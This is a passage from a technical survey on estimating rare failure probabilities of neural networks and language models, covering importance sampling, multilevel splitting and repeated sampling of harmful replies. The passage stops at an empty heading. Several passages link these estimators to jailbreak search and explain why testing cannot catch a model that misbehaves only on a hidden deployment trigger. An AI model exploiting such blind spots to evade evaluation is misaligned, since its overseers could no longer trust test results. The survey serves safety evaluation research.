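Someone checking a record of random tests, whether it supports or refutes a claim, can rerun the listed inputs but can't tell from the list whether the tester chose them at random. A dishonest tester could have left out the failures. Public randomness solves this problem. The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, so that nobody can change them unnoticed. A public source, such as a lottery draw, then supplies a random number, and an agreed program turns it into the test inputs. If the developer could choose the number, they could try 14 numbers,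 and a model that fails slightly more often than the tolerance allows would have about an even chance of passing a 95% confidence test at least once.

This works best when a program can generate inputs from D. The pharmacy would instead have to fix its log of customers' questions in advance and use the public number to select entries from it. The checker would still have to trust that the log is genuine. For a language model, the public number must also determine how the model draws its tokens.

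Rerunning every test in a record takes as much computing as the original tests, and spot checks provide much weaker evidence. Suppose a record lists three million passes, and a checker reruns a random 300 of them without finding an error. The checker can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the entries are false. But that still allows up to 30,000 failures, so the checker has learned no more than they would have from running 300 tests of their own.

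### Turning worst-case bounds into probabilistic ones

Hardness results concern the worst possible networks, and an algorithm may do much better on a particular one. One approach is to replace the network with a simpler function that is never safer than the network, and calculate that function's failure probability. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) did this for image classifiers under random noise.

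They started from existing tools for universal claims. For all images in a perturbation ball, where each pixel may change by at most r, these tools compute a linear function that never exceeds the classifier's lead over a rival class:

L(x) = A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + … + d.

If L is positive throughout the ball, so is the lead. Let μ be the value of L at the original image. An attacker can lower L by at most r times the sum of the |Aᵢ|. If μ is greater than this amount, no image in the ball changes the prediction to that rival.

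Random noise rarely pushes every pixel in the worst direction at once. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and symmetric around zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives

failure probability ≤ exp(−μ² / (2r²(A₁² + A₂² + …))).

For a 784-pixel image in which all the Aᵢ have the same size w, the worst-case guarantee requires μ > 784wr, while μ ≥ 120wr is enough for a tolerance of 10^-4. For the same L, the tolerance would allow noise about 6.5 times as large.

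The gains in the experiments were much smaller. These are the results for ReLU networks with the better of the two bounding methods that Weng and colleagues tried, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR):

| Network | Largest r, no exceptions | Largest r, ε = 10^-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 78.9% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 33.9% |
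| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% |

The linear lower bound L must stay below the classifier's lead throughout the ball. As the ball's radius r grows, L drops further below the lead, and in deep networks it drops quickly. For the CIFAR network with 2,048 neurons per layer, raising the permitted failure probability ε from 0.01% to 95% increases r only from 0.00264 to 0.00265. The linear approximation was therefore the limiting factor for that network, and a larger ε would barely have helped. If pixel values span a range of 1, as is usual, a radius of 0.00264 is less than one step of 8-bit colour.

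The calculation required almost no computation beyond the worst-case analysis, and it ran on a laptop in 2018. But its result depends on the noise being independent across pixels, and a smudge on a camera lens changes many neighbouring pixels together.

### Proving part of the input space safe and sampling the rest

Mangal and colleagues proposed using a proof to narrow the set of inputs a tester has to search. Their property is that the network's outputs for two similar inputs should differ by at most k times the difference between the inputs. They place two copies of the network side by side, so that each input to the combined network is a pair of inputs to the original.

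Their algorithm then applies abstract interpretation, a technique that follows sets of values through a program instead of single values. It works backwards from the outputs that violate the property to flat-sided regions that contain every violating pair. These regions usually also contain many harmless pairs, so the algorithm samples inside them to estimate how much of their probability comes from violating pairs. It uses importance sampling to make the estimate more precise.

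This could save many tests. If the regions have total probability q under D, an overall failure probability of at most ε corresponds to a failure rate of at most ε/q inside them. The zero-failure rule then requires about 3q/ε tests instead of 3/ε. With q = 10^-3 and ε = 10^-6, that is 3,000 tests instead of three million. If q is below ε, no tests are necessary.

But the algorithm as published doesn't give a sound bound. Its last step compares the estimate with ε without allowing for sampling error, so an unlucky sample can make it accept a network it should reject. The paper is a short proposal without experiments, so it gives no evidence that the regions would be small for a network of realistic size.

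### Exact counts and branch and bound

A more direct method is to divide the input space into pieces that are each entirely safe or entirely failing, then add up the sizes of the failing pieces. The exact counter that Marzari and colleagues describe uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any failing input and whether it contains any safe one. If it contains both, the counter cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half.

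Computing the fraction took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five or ten inputs, the computation hit the 24-hour limit. It also ran out of time on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The property tested on these networks, which Pham and colleagues also tested, concerns an intruder that is distant and much slower. Deciding whether any input violates this property was much faster. A standard verifier found a violation in about 8 seconds for each of three networks, and took 74 and 85 seconds to prove that two others had none.

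Marzari and colleagues therefore also built an approximate counter, CountingProVe, which resembles the halving method for an NP oracle:

1. Sample failing inputs and cut the region so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. Keep one side at random.
3. Repeat until an exact counter can finish the remaining piece in a fraction of a second.
4. Double that count once for every cut, then reduce the result by about 1.4%.

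Before the reduction, the result equals the true count on average, however uneven the cuts are. So, by Markov's inequality, the reduced result is too high at most 98.6% of the time. The algorithm repeats the procedure 350 times and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only if all 350 are, and the probability of that is below 1%. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit on the number of failing ones.

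On ACAS Xu, the intervals were on average 2.8 percentage points wide, and each took about four hours to compute. Plain random testing does far better at these failure rates. At a rate of 3%, about 1,000 random tests give an equally narrow interval with 99% confidence. CountingProVe uses up to three million samples to place each cut, and counting the failures among three million random inputs would give an interval about 0.05 percentage points wide. When failures are too rare to appear in a random sample, repeated halving could in principle have an advantage, but the algorithm then has no failing inputs to guide its cuts and makes them at random. Its lower limit remains valid but may be far below the true rate.

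Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute upper and lower bounds on the failure probability that improve as the program runs and need no δ. Their algorithm divides the input space into rectangles and computes a range containing all the network's outputs on each one. For example, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2. If the range shows that the whole rectangle is safe, or that all of it fails, the algorithm adds the rectangle's probability to the corresponding total. Otherwise, it cuts the rectangle in two, starting with the most probable rectangles. At any point, the true failure probability is at least the total for failing rectangles and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided rectangles.

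The table gives their results for three ACAS Xu networks and the same property. The exact rates come from a later counter by Marzari and colleagues, which ran on more powerful hardware.

| Network | Exact failure rate | Time for exact count | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% |
| N4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.00–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% |
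| N5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% |

The bounds are a large improvement on exact counting, but random testing is still much faster. With 99.9% confidence, about 15,000 random tests would give an interval as narrow as the one-hour result for N4,3, and a network this small can process that many inputs in about a second. The hour-long computation removes the 0.1% chance of error and produces a list of rectangles that a checker can verify one by one without trusting the search that found them. However, Boetius and colleagues note that their implementation ignores the computer's rounding errors, which a strict proof would have to include.

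The undecided rectangles lie along the boundary between safe and failing inputs. After an hour, they still contained 0.2% to 0.6% of the probability. To support a tolerance of 10^-6, the algorithm would have to reduce their share below that level, and the number of rectangles along a boundary grows quickly with the number of input variables. Boetius and colleagues also checked whether small networks that predict income from census data favour one sex. For networks with ten neurons, the algorithm finished within 30 minutes on a desktop computer with up to seven input variables, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations. Adding neurons had little effect on the running time, even with 10,000 of them, but the larger networks were no better at predicting income and may have learned equally simple boundaries.

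Dividing the input space into rectangles is impractical for images, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels just once gives 2^784 rectangles. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead picks a neuron whose weighted sum could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately. In each case the neuron is exactly linear, so the linear bounds on the whole network become tighter. Wang and Tsiotras report that this consistently beats earlier methods on problems with medium- and high-dimensional inputs, including MNIST and CIFAR classifiers. They also prove that for ReLU networks it reaches a correct verdict after finitely many splits, although N undecided neurons can produce as many as 2^N cases.

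Each case now covers a region with slanted sides, whose probability is harder to compute than a rectangle's. Boetius and colleagues had called this the main obstacle to splitting on neurons. Wang and Tsiotras focus on Gaussian noise, for which they consider the calculation easy, and suggest numerical integration or random sampling for other distributions. If the probabilities come from sampling, the final bound is no longer certain and needs a δ again.

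### Aircraft that respond at random

A network that controls something makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects which inputs come next. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability that a series of such decisions ends badly. It studies an open-source system that gives a pilot an instruction once a second to climb, descend or carry on. The system uses a separate network for each possible previous instruction, and each network has four inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons.

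The randomness comes from how the aircraft move. The other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or do neither. The pilot's own aircraft usually follows the previous instruction, but 20% of the time it accelerates the wrong way. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the possible situations into cells, and use a network verifier to find every instruction that the network could give somewhere in each cell.
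2. Assign a probability of 1 to all cells in which the aircraft are dangerously close.
3. Work backwards from these cells. For each earlier cell, assume the worst instruction found in step 1 and, for each random movement, the worst cell that the aircraft could reach. Average over the movements to get an upper bound on the probability of a near-collision.

These pessimistic assumptions keep the upper bound valid, but they make it too loose to be useful when the cells are large. In a simplified version with the other aircraft's initial vertical speed fixed, 340,000 cells gave an upper bound of 1. Splitting cells where the assumptions mattered most lowered the bound to 0.0305 with 8.9 million cells and 0.0268 with 12 million. The 12-million-cell calculation took an hour and three quarters.

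For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved that the probability of a near-collision is below 0.0605 from every starting situation 40 seconds before the aircraft would pass each other. This probability is over the aircraft's movements. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The bound is far above the rates that aviation regulators require, partly because it covers the worst starting situation and assumes that pilots often move the wrong way. In the cases that Katz and colleagues checked with 1,000 simulations per starting point, the bounds were only somewhat higher than the simulated rates.

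The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, so Katz and colleagues expect the method to work for controllers that receive a few physical measurements, but not for those that receive images.

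## Guided search for rare failures

If a model's failure probability is far below 1/n, a tester who runs n random inputs will almost certainly see no failures and would naturally estimate the probability as zero. With 65,536 inputs and a failure probability of 10^-9, only about one run in 15,000 would include a failure. A tester who sees no failures can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic, a failure with probability 10^-10 would occur about every four days, and one with probability 10^-20 practically never. Researchers have therefore tried steering the tests towards inputs likely to cause failures and then correcting the estimate for the steering.

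### Sampling where the failures are

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution Q, called the proposal, under which failures are common. Let D(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of input x under the two distributions, and let f(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability p is the average of f under D:

p = Σ D(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · f(x).

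The second sum is an average under Q, in which each failure has the weight D(x)/Q(x). The tester can therefore draw inputs from Q, add up the weights of the ones that fail and divide by the number of draws. If Q makes an input 1,000 times as common as it is under D, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure.

In Germany, questions that give a weight in pounds make up one in 10,000 of those the pharmacy's bot receives. The bot fails on 1% of them, so p = 10^-6. Suppose the pharmacy tests 10,000 questions, half of them in pounds and half from the rest of the stream. Questions in pounds are 5,000 times as common in this test as under D, so each gets an importance weight of 1/5,000. About 50 of them fail, and the estimate is 50 × (1/5,000) / 10,000 = 10^-6. With 50 failures, the typical error is about 14%. Plain sampling would need about 50 million questions to find 50 failures.

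An ideal proposal would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to their probability under D. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give p exactly. But to construct this proposal, the tester would already have to know the failure set and p.

A poor proposal can produce a badly wrong estimate without any warning. Suppose the bot also recommends an overdose in 1% of questions about dialysis patients, which make up one question in 1,000. The true failure probability is now 1.1 × 10^-5. Only 5,000 of the pharmacy's test questions come from outside the pounds group, and there is a 95% chance that none of them triggers the second fault. The pharmacy then still reports 10^-6, give or take 14%, which is 11 times too low. In the other 5% of cases, usually one dialysis question fails. Its weight is about 2, so the estimate jumps to about 2 × 10^-4, which is 18 times too high. The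 estimate is correct only when averaged over many repetitions.

The identity above holds only if Q gives nonzero probability to every failing input that can occur under D. If the pharmacy tested only questions in pounds, for example, even the average would be wrong.

Importance sampling also doesn't reduce the number of tests needed for a sound upper bound on the failure rate, unless the tester has other grounds for ruling out failures outside the inputs it targets. The 5,000 passes outside the pounds group only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate there is below about 6 × 10^-4.

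### Learning a proposal from failures

The pharmacy had to guess that pounds were a problem. The cross-entropy method, which dates from the 1990s, finds such patterns automatically. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to measure how often language models get school arithmetic problems wrong. They wrote nine templates with slots for names and numbers, generated about 100,000 versions of each, and treated all versions as equally likely. Each model answered each problem several times, and its most common answer counted.

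The failures were highly concentrated. One template asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, worked out 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Problems containing the fraction 2/7 accounted for about 82% of its failures on that template. The search for such patterns works as follows:

1. Start with a proposal that makes all the values in each slot equally likely.
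2. Draw problems from the proposal and run the model on them.
3. Calculate how often each value appears among the failures, using the weights D(x)/Q(x).
4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards these frequencies and return to step 2.
5. After ten rounds, mix the proposal with the original distribution and use the mixture for importance sampling.

The mixing in step 5 prevents extreme weights. If a tenth of the mixture comes from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

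For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than plain sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval, but this was an outlier. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with the most votes and a 10% mixture, the median reduction was a factor of 4.6, and one combination had no reduction. Voting helped because it removed occasional slips and left the errors that a model makes consistently. With four votes instead of 16, the factor of 156 fell to 1.06.

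The measurements showed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed on 0.061% of problems and gpt-oss-20b on 0.025%.

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure probability of 10^-5. The lowest failure rate that Kim and colleagues estimated with their method was about 1.7 × 10^-4. On nine combinations of model and template, they found no failures in about 100,000 problems, and they left these combinations out of the savings results. Their search can't start in such cases, because if step 2 produces no failures, the proposal doesn't change and the tester is still doing plain sampling.

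### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Before finding any failures, a tester can often guide the search with a score that shows how close each input came to failing. Multilevel splitting does this. Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 for estimating how many particles get through a barrier, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks.

For an image classifier, the score can be its lead for the correct answer, which falls to zero or below when the classifier fails. If L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = 0 are thresholds for the lead, then

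p = P(lead ≤ L₁) × P(lead ≤ L₂, given lead ≤ L₁) × … × P(lead ≤ 0, given lead ≤ L_{K−1}).

If the thresholds are close enough together, each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The adaptive version of the algorithm chooses the thresholds as it runs:

1. Draw 10,000 random images from the perturbation ball and compute the lead on each.
2. Set the threshold so that a tenth of the images are at or below it, and discard the others. If more than a tenth already have a lead of zero or less, set the threshold to zero instead.
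3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 images again.
4. Change each copy in 1,000 small random steps. Undo any step that leaves the ball or raises the lead above the threshold.
5. Return to step 2, and stop once the threshold has reached zero. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round.

Suppose the thresholds turn out to be leads of 9, 6, 4, 2.5, 1 and 0, and a tenth of the images survive each time. The estimate is then 0.1^6 = 10^-6. Step 4 needs the random steps because the copies would otherwise be identical, and the 10,000 images would contain no more information than the 1,000 survivors.

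If the random steps spread the copies perfectly, this estimate has a typical error of about 7%. The method takes roughly 50 million runs of the network, mostly in step 4. With the same number of runs, plain sampling would have a typical error of 14%, so the gain is small for a failure probability of 10^-6. But each tenfold drop in that probability adds only one round. Estimating a probability of 10^-12 takes about 110 million runs, whereas plain sampling would need about 100 trillion for similar accuracy.

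When a network has no failures, the original algorithm never stops, because the threshold keeps approaching zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report zero. In one experiment they set this minimum at e^-250, about 3 × 10^-109.

They first tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network came with 500 properties to check, and exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of them have counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample to each of the 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes per property and missed eight of them. Both methods correctly found no counterexamples to the other 328.

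Splitting also worked on larger image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters. It agreed closely with plain sampling when failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. Webb and colleagues had no independent figure to compare with their estimates for much rarer failures.

In another experiment, they tracked a digit classifier's failure probability while training made it more robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For changes of up to 0.3, the failure probability began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data. The robust training method could also certify images, but it ran out of memory for these larger changes.

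### Rare outputs of small language models

Text is harder to search than images, because a tester can't change a word by a tiny amount. Wu and Hilton, at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), built a test that let them compare search methods with the true answer. They used small language models with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a short text and outputs the token with the highest score, so the output isn't random. A "failure" occurs when the model outputs one particular target token.

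Wu and Hilton drew the texts from eight artificial distributions: hexadecimal strings, capitalised words from Python code, Python fragments that start with "if", Python fragments that end with a colon, shouting in capitals, English words, Spanish words, and a pattern that pairs letters with words. In each distribution, the tokens are independent. They obtained the true probabilities by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) texts per distribution. In most cases they then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could use about 2^16 (65,536) model runs per target.

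Two of their four methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes tokens more common if they tend to raise the target's score. At each position i, the proposal is

Q_i(x) ∝ D_i(x) · exp(s_i(x)/T),

where s_i(x) estimates how much token x at that position raises the target's score. The estimate comes from the gradient, which shows how the score responds to small changes in the model's input. T controls how strongly the proposal favours helpful tokens. The method updates s_i after every 256 texts. It still chooses each token separately, so it can miss combinations, such as a target whose score rises only when the last two tokens are the same.

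Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find combinations, because its proposal depends on the target's score for the whole text:

Q(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(score(x)/T).

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible texts. At each step, it uses the gradient to suggest a replacement for one token, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit texts in proportion to their probability under Q. Wu and Hilton adapted the way it suggests replacements from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

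The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary random texts. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records how far the target's score falls below the highest score, treats this gap as normally distributed, and calculates how often it would be zero.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the model's last internal vector, a list of 512 numbers from which the model computes its token scores. It splits each vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder uncorrelated with that part. It then combines every first part with every remainder, as if they were independent, so 65,536 texts yield 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors for which the target token gets the highest score.

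Suppose the target wins only when the first part and the remainder are both unusual, and each is unusual in one text in a thousand. If the two are independent, both are unusual in only one text in a million, so 65,536 texts will probably contain no example. But they will contain about 65 unusual first parts and 65 unusual remainders. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 4,300 win, so the method correctly estimates 10^-6. If the two parts are never unusual in the same text, which is possible even when they are uncorrelated, the true probability is zero, but the method still returns 10^-6.

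To score the estimates, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln r − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula, ax^c + b, whose constants they fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. The table shows the average losses after this adjustment. The first row shows the lowest average loss possible when giving the same estimate for every target.

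| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On average, the two importance sampling methods each beat both extrapolation methods. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models having more complex interactions between tokens. The results also varied between distributions. On the Spanish texts, for example, ITGIS was clearly better than MHIS at every model size.

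Even the best results are imprecise. An estimator that always underestimated by a factor of four, or always overestimated by a factor of eleven, would have a loss of about 1.5. More samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling, so its independence assumption was limiting it.

The failure tested is also very different from the ones that worry developers. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a simple filter could block a single unwanted token, whereas serious failures probably involve long outputs or actions in the outside world. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a shorter account of the work, adds that more advanced sampling methods might have done better than the two the researchers tried.

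### How the scoring changes the ranking

Wu and Hilton's adjustment needs true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. It also turns every estimate of zero into a small positive number. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without it. For a true probability p and an estimate e, their loss is

p^(α−2) · ∫ₚᵉ (t − p)(t + c)^(−α) dt.

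The small constant c keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too high or too low gives a loss of about 3. At α = 2, the loss is almost the same as Itakura–Saito, so it penalizes underestimates more. With the value of c that Parulekar and Liu use for α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10^-9 and about 3,400 if it is 10^-5.

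Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal vectors instead of its texts. It scores each vector by the target token's lead over the best other token. The method starts with 2,000 vectors from random texts, then repeatedly discards those with the lowest scores, copies the others and moves the copies by small random steps, which are possible because vectors are lists of numbers. The steps follow a probability distribution that the researchers chose to approximate the vectors from ordinary texts, with thicker tails than a normal distribution to allow for extreme values.

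The table shows the average losses for the four-layer model under all three ways of scoring.

| Method | Wu and Hilton's loss, after adjustment | New loss, α = 1.5 | New loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting on internal vectors | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

The importance sampling methods fell from first place to last because they often found no text that produced the target and so returned zero. Parulekar and Liu had also corrected an error in the QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

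With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With a heavier penalty for underestimates, QLD had the lowest loss at all three sizes because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

For a probabilistic safety claim, an underestimate is the more dangerous error, because it can lead someone to accept a model that fails too often. This favours QLD, but its upward bias is only a tendency in these experiments, so its estimate isn't a sound bound.

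Splitting's lead under symmetric error penalties is also fragile. A true probability of 10^-9 corresponds to only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion texts, so the "true" value has a typical error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently, although it kept an advantage on the rarest of the remaining targets. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each estimate.

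Splitting on internal vectors can reach vectors that no real text produces, and its estimate depends on the distribution assumed for those vectors. When Parulekar and Liu replaced their thick-tailed distribution with a normal one in a check on 12 hexadecimal targets, the share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low rose from 8% to 92%. They describe the method as a diagnostic tool that cannot certify a model as safe.

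### Failures that the search never reaches

When a method searches through inputs, its estimate covers only the failures it has found. A region the search never visits contributes zero to the estimate, whatever its true probability.

Suppose a perturbation ball contains two failure regions. The first has a probability of 10^-9, and the classifier's lead declines gradually towards it. The second has a probability of 10^-6, but the lead stays high right up to its edge. Multilevel splitting follows the gradual decline and finds the first region in every run. With 10,000 starting images, there is a 1% chance that at least one starts inside the second region. The other 99% of runs give similar estimates, all about 1,000 times too low, unless their random steps happen to enter the second region.

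Agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Parulekar and Liu ran their own method and QLD five times on each of 264 targets. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in the errors, so nearly all of the error was the same each time.

Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a particular hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. But we can estimate it as about 2^-256 by treating the output as random.

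They also point out that importance sampling is closely related to red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Any red-teaming method can serve as an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights. An estimate of zero then means only that the attack failed, and a better attack might succeed. ARC notes that Webb and colleagues' method of splitting on inputs has the same limitation.

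This is a serious problem for one use Wu and Hilton have in mind, detecting a model that behaves well in testing and badly only when it finds signs of real use. They suggest testing the model on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. But suppose the sign is a 20-digit code. A random code would be correct with probability 10^-20, and if the model's scores contain no information about the right digits, a guided search is no better than guessing.

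A search that finds failures can still provide sound evidence against a model. If the samples are independent and the weights exact, the importance sampling estimate is on average no higher than the true failure probability, even when the proposal misses some failures. By Markov's inequality, the estimate is more than 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 10^-4 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at least 5 × 10^-6, which refutes a claim with a tolerance of 10^-6. The estimate provides no matching upper limit, because the missed failures could have any probability that ordinary random tests haven't excluded.

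## Rare harmful outputs of large language models

The elicitation probability of a single prompt can be too small to notice in a short test. After 100 refusals in a row, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a harmful reply to that prompt is below about 3%. If the chance is one in 10,000, a tester who samples 100 replies will see no harmful replies 99% of the time. But if a million users send the same prompt, they will get about 100 harmful replies.

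Many safety tests sample only one reply per prompt. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a refusal in such a test shows that the sampled reply was safe, but not how likely the model was to give a harmful one.

Angell and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling affects the chance of getting a harmful reply. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and gave them to five open-weight models trained to refuse such requests, without adding any jailbreak text. For each request, they generated one reply by always taking the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 replies at random. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1, and they counted replies scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

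| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one reply, but not after 10,000.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

Sampling ten thousand replies to each request produces 3.1 million replies per model, which is still too few to measure probabilities far below 10^-4. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, with a less safe version of the same model as the proposal. They make this version by altering the model's internal activations as it runs, and then blend it with the original. This requires access to the model's weights.

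Each harmful reply's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the blend. Both probabilities are easy to compute, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to some prompt one time in 10,000, and the blend does so half the time. If the blend makes every harmful reply 5,000 times as likely, 500 replies from it are enough to estimate the original model's probability of a harmful reply with a typical relative error of 4.5%. Ordinary sampling would need about five million replies to be as accurate.

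Real proposals don't raise the probability of every harmful reply by the same factor, and small differences build up over a long reply. If the original model makes each token of a 500-token reply 10% more likely than the blend does, it is 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10^20, times as likely to produce the whole reply. The blend will almost never produce that reply, so the estimate will almost always leave it out. Blending in the original model limits such mismatches. Angell and colleagues also tried many settings on a tenth of the requests and chose the one that best matched the harmful replies they had found.

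They report that their estimates match those from 10,000 ordinary replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 10^-4. They also measured two other faults, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, using 20 harmless but leading prompts for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the fault was rarer.

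### How far the reference values reach

The 10,000 ordinary replies give imprecise estimates of probabilities near 10^-4, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge. If the true probability is exactly 10^-4, they contain one harmful reply on average and none 37% of the time. If they contain one harmful reply, the 95% confidence interval for the probability is about 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4.

The comparison also excludes requests that produced no harmful replies in ordinary sampling. Among requests whose true probability of a harmful reply is 10^-4, the remaining reference values are on average about 1.6 times too high. At 10^-6, any remaining reference value is at least 100 times too high. The experiment therefore supports the method down to about 10^-4 but can't confirm the much smaller estimates the method sometimes produces, such as 5 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4.

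Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of its prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to break any safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million, but for one paraphrase of it, the estimate was 19%. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates easily produce harmful replies.

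A proposal may also produce many failures that look nothing like the original model's. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a billion replies from the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 prompts and each at most 50 tokens long. It uses simple text patterns to find replies that show behaviors such as swearing or switching to Chinese, including behaviors with probabilities as low as 10^-5. It then compares these real examples with those that various proposals produce.

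When someone asks what "get sandbagged" means, the model swears in about one reply in 18,000. No method of sampling these rare replies both took little compute and represented them accurately. One method altered the model's activations, and one of its samples was gibberish containing a swear word. Another gave the original model specially written instructions. A typical swearing reply from the model without those instructions was about e^25, or 70 billion, times less probable among this method's swearing replies than among the model's own.

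Fine-tuning on real examples reduced this factor to about 20, but took 3.7 million runs of the model. The same number of ordinary replies would include about 200 with swearing, which is enough to measure the probability to within about 7% without any proposal.

Blending with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, improved every method that Xun and colleagues tried it on. Proposals that matched the real examples better also gave more accurate probabilities. Every method did worse on two behaviors that only a judge model could recognize, with replies of up to 2,048 tokens, than on the short replies.

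### Estimates down to one in a billion

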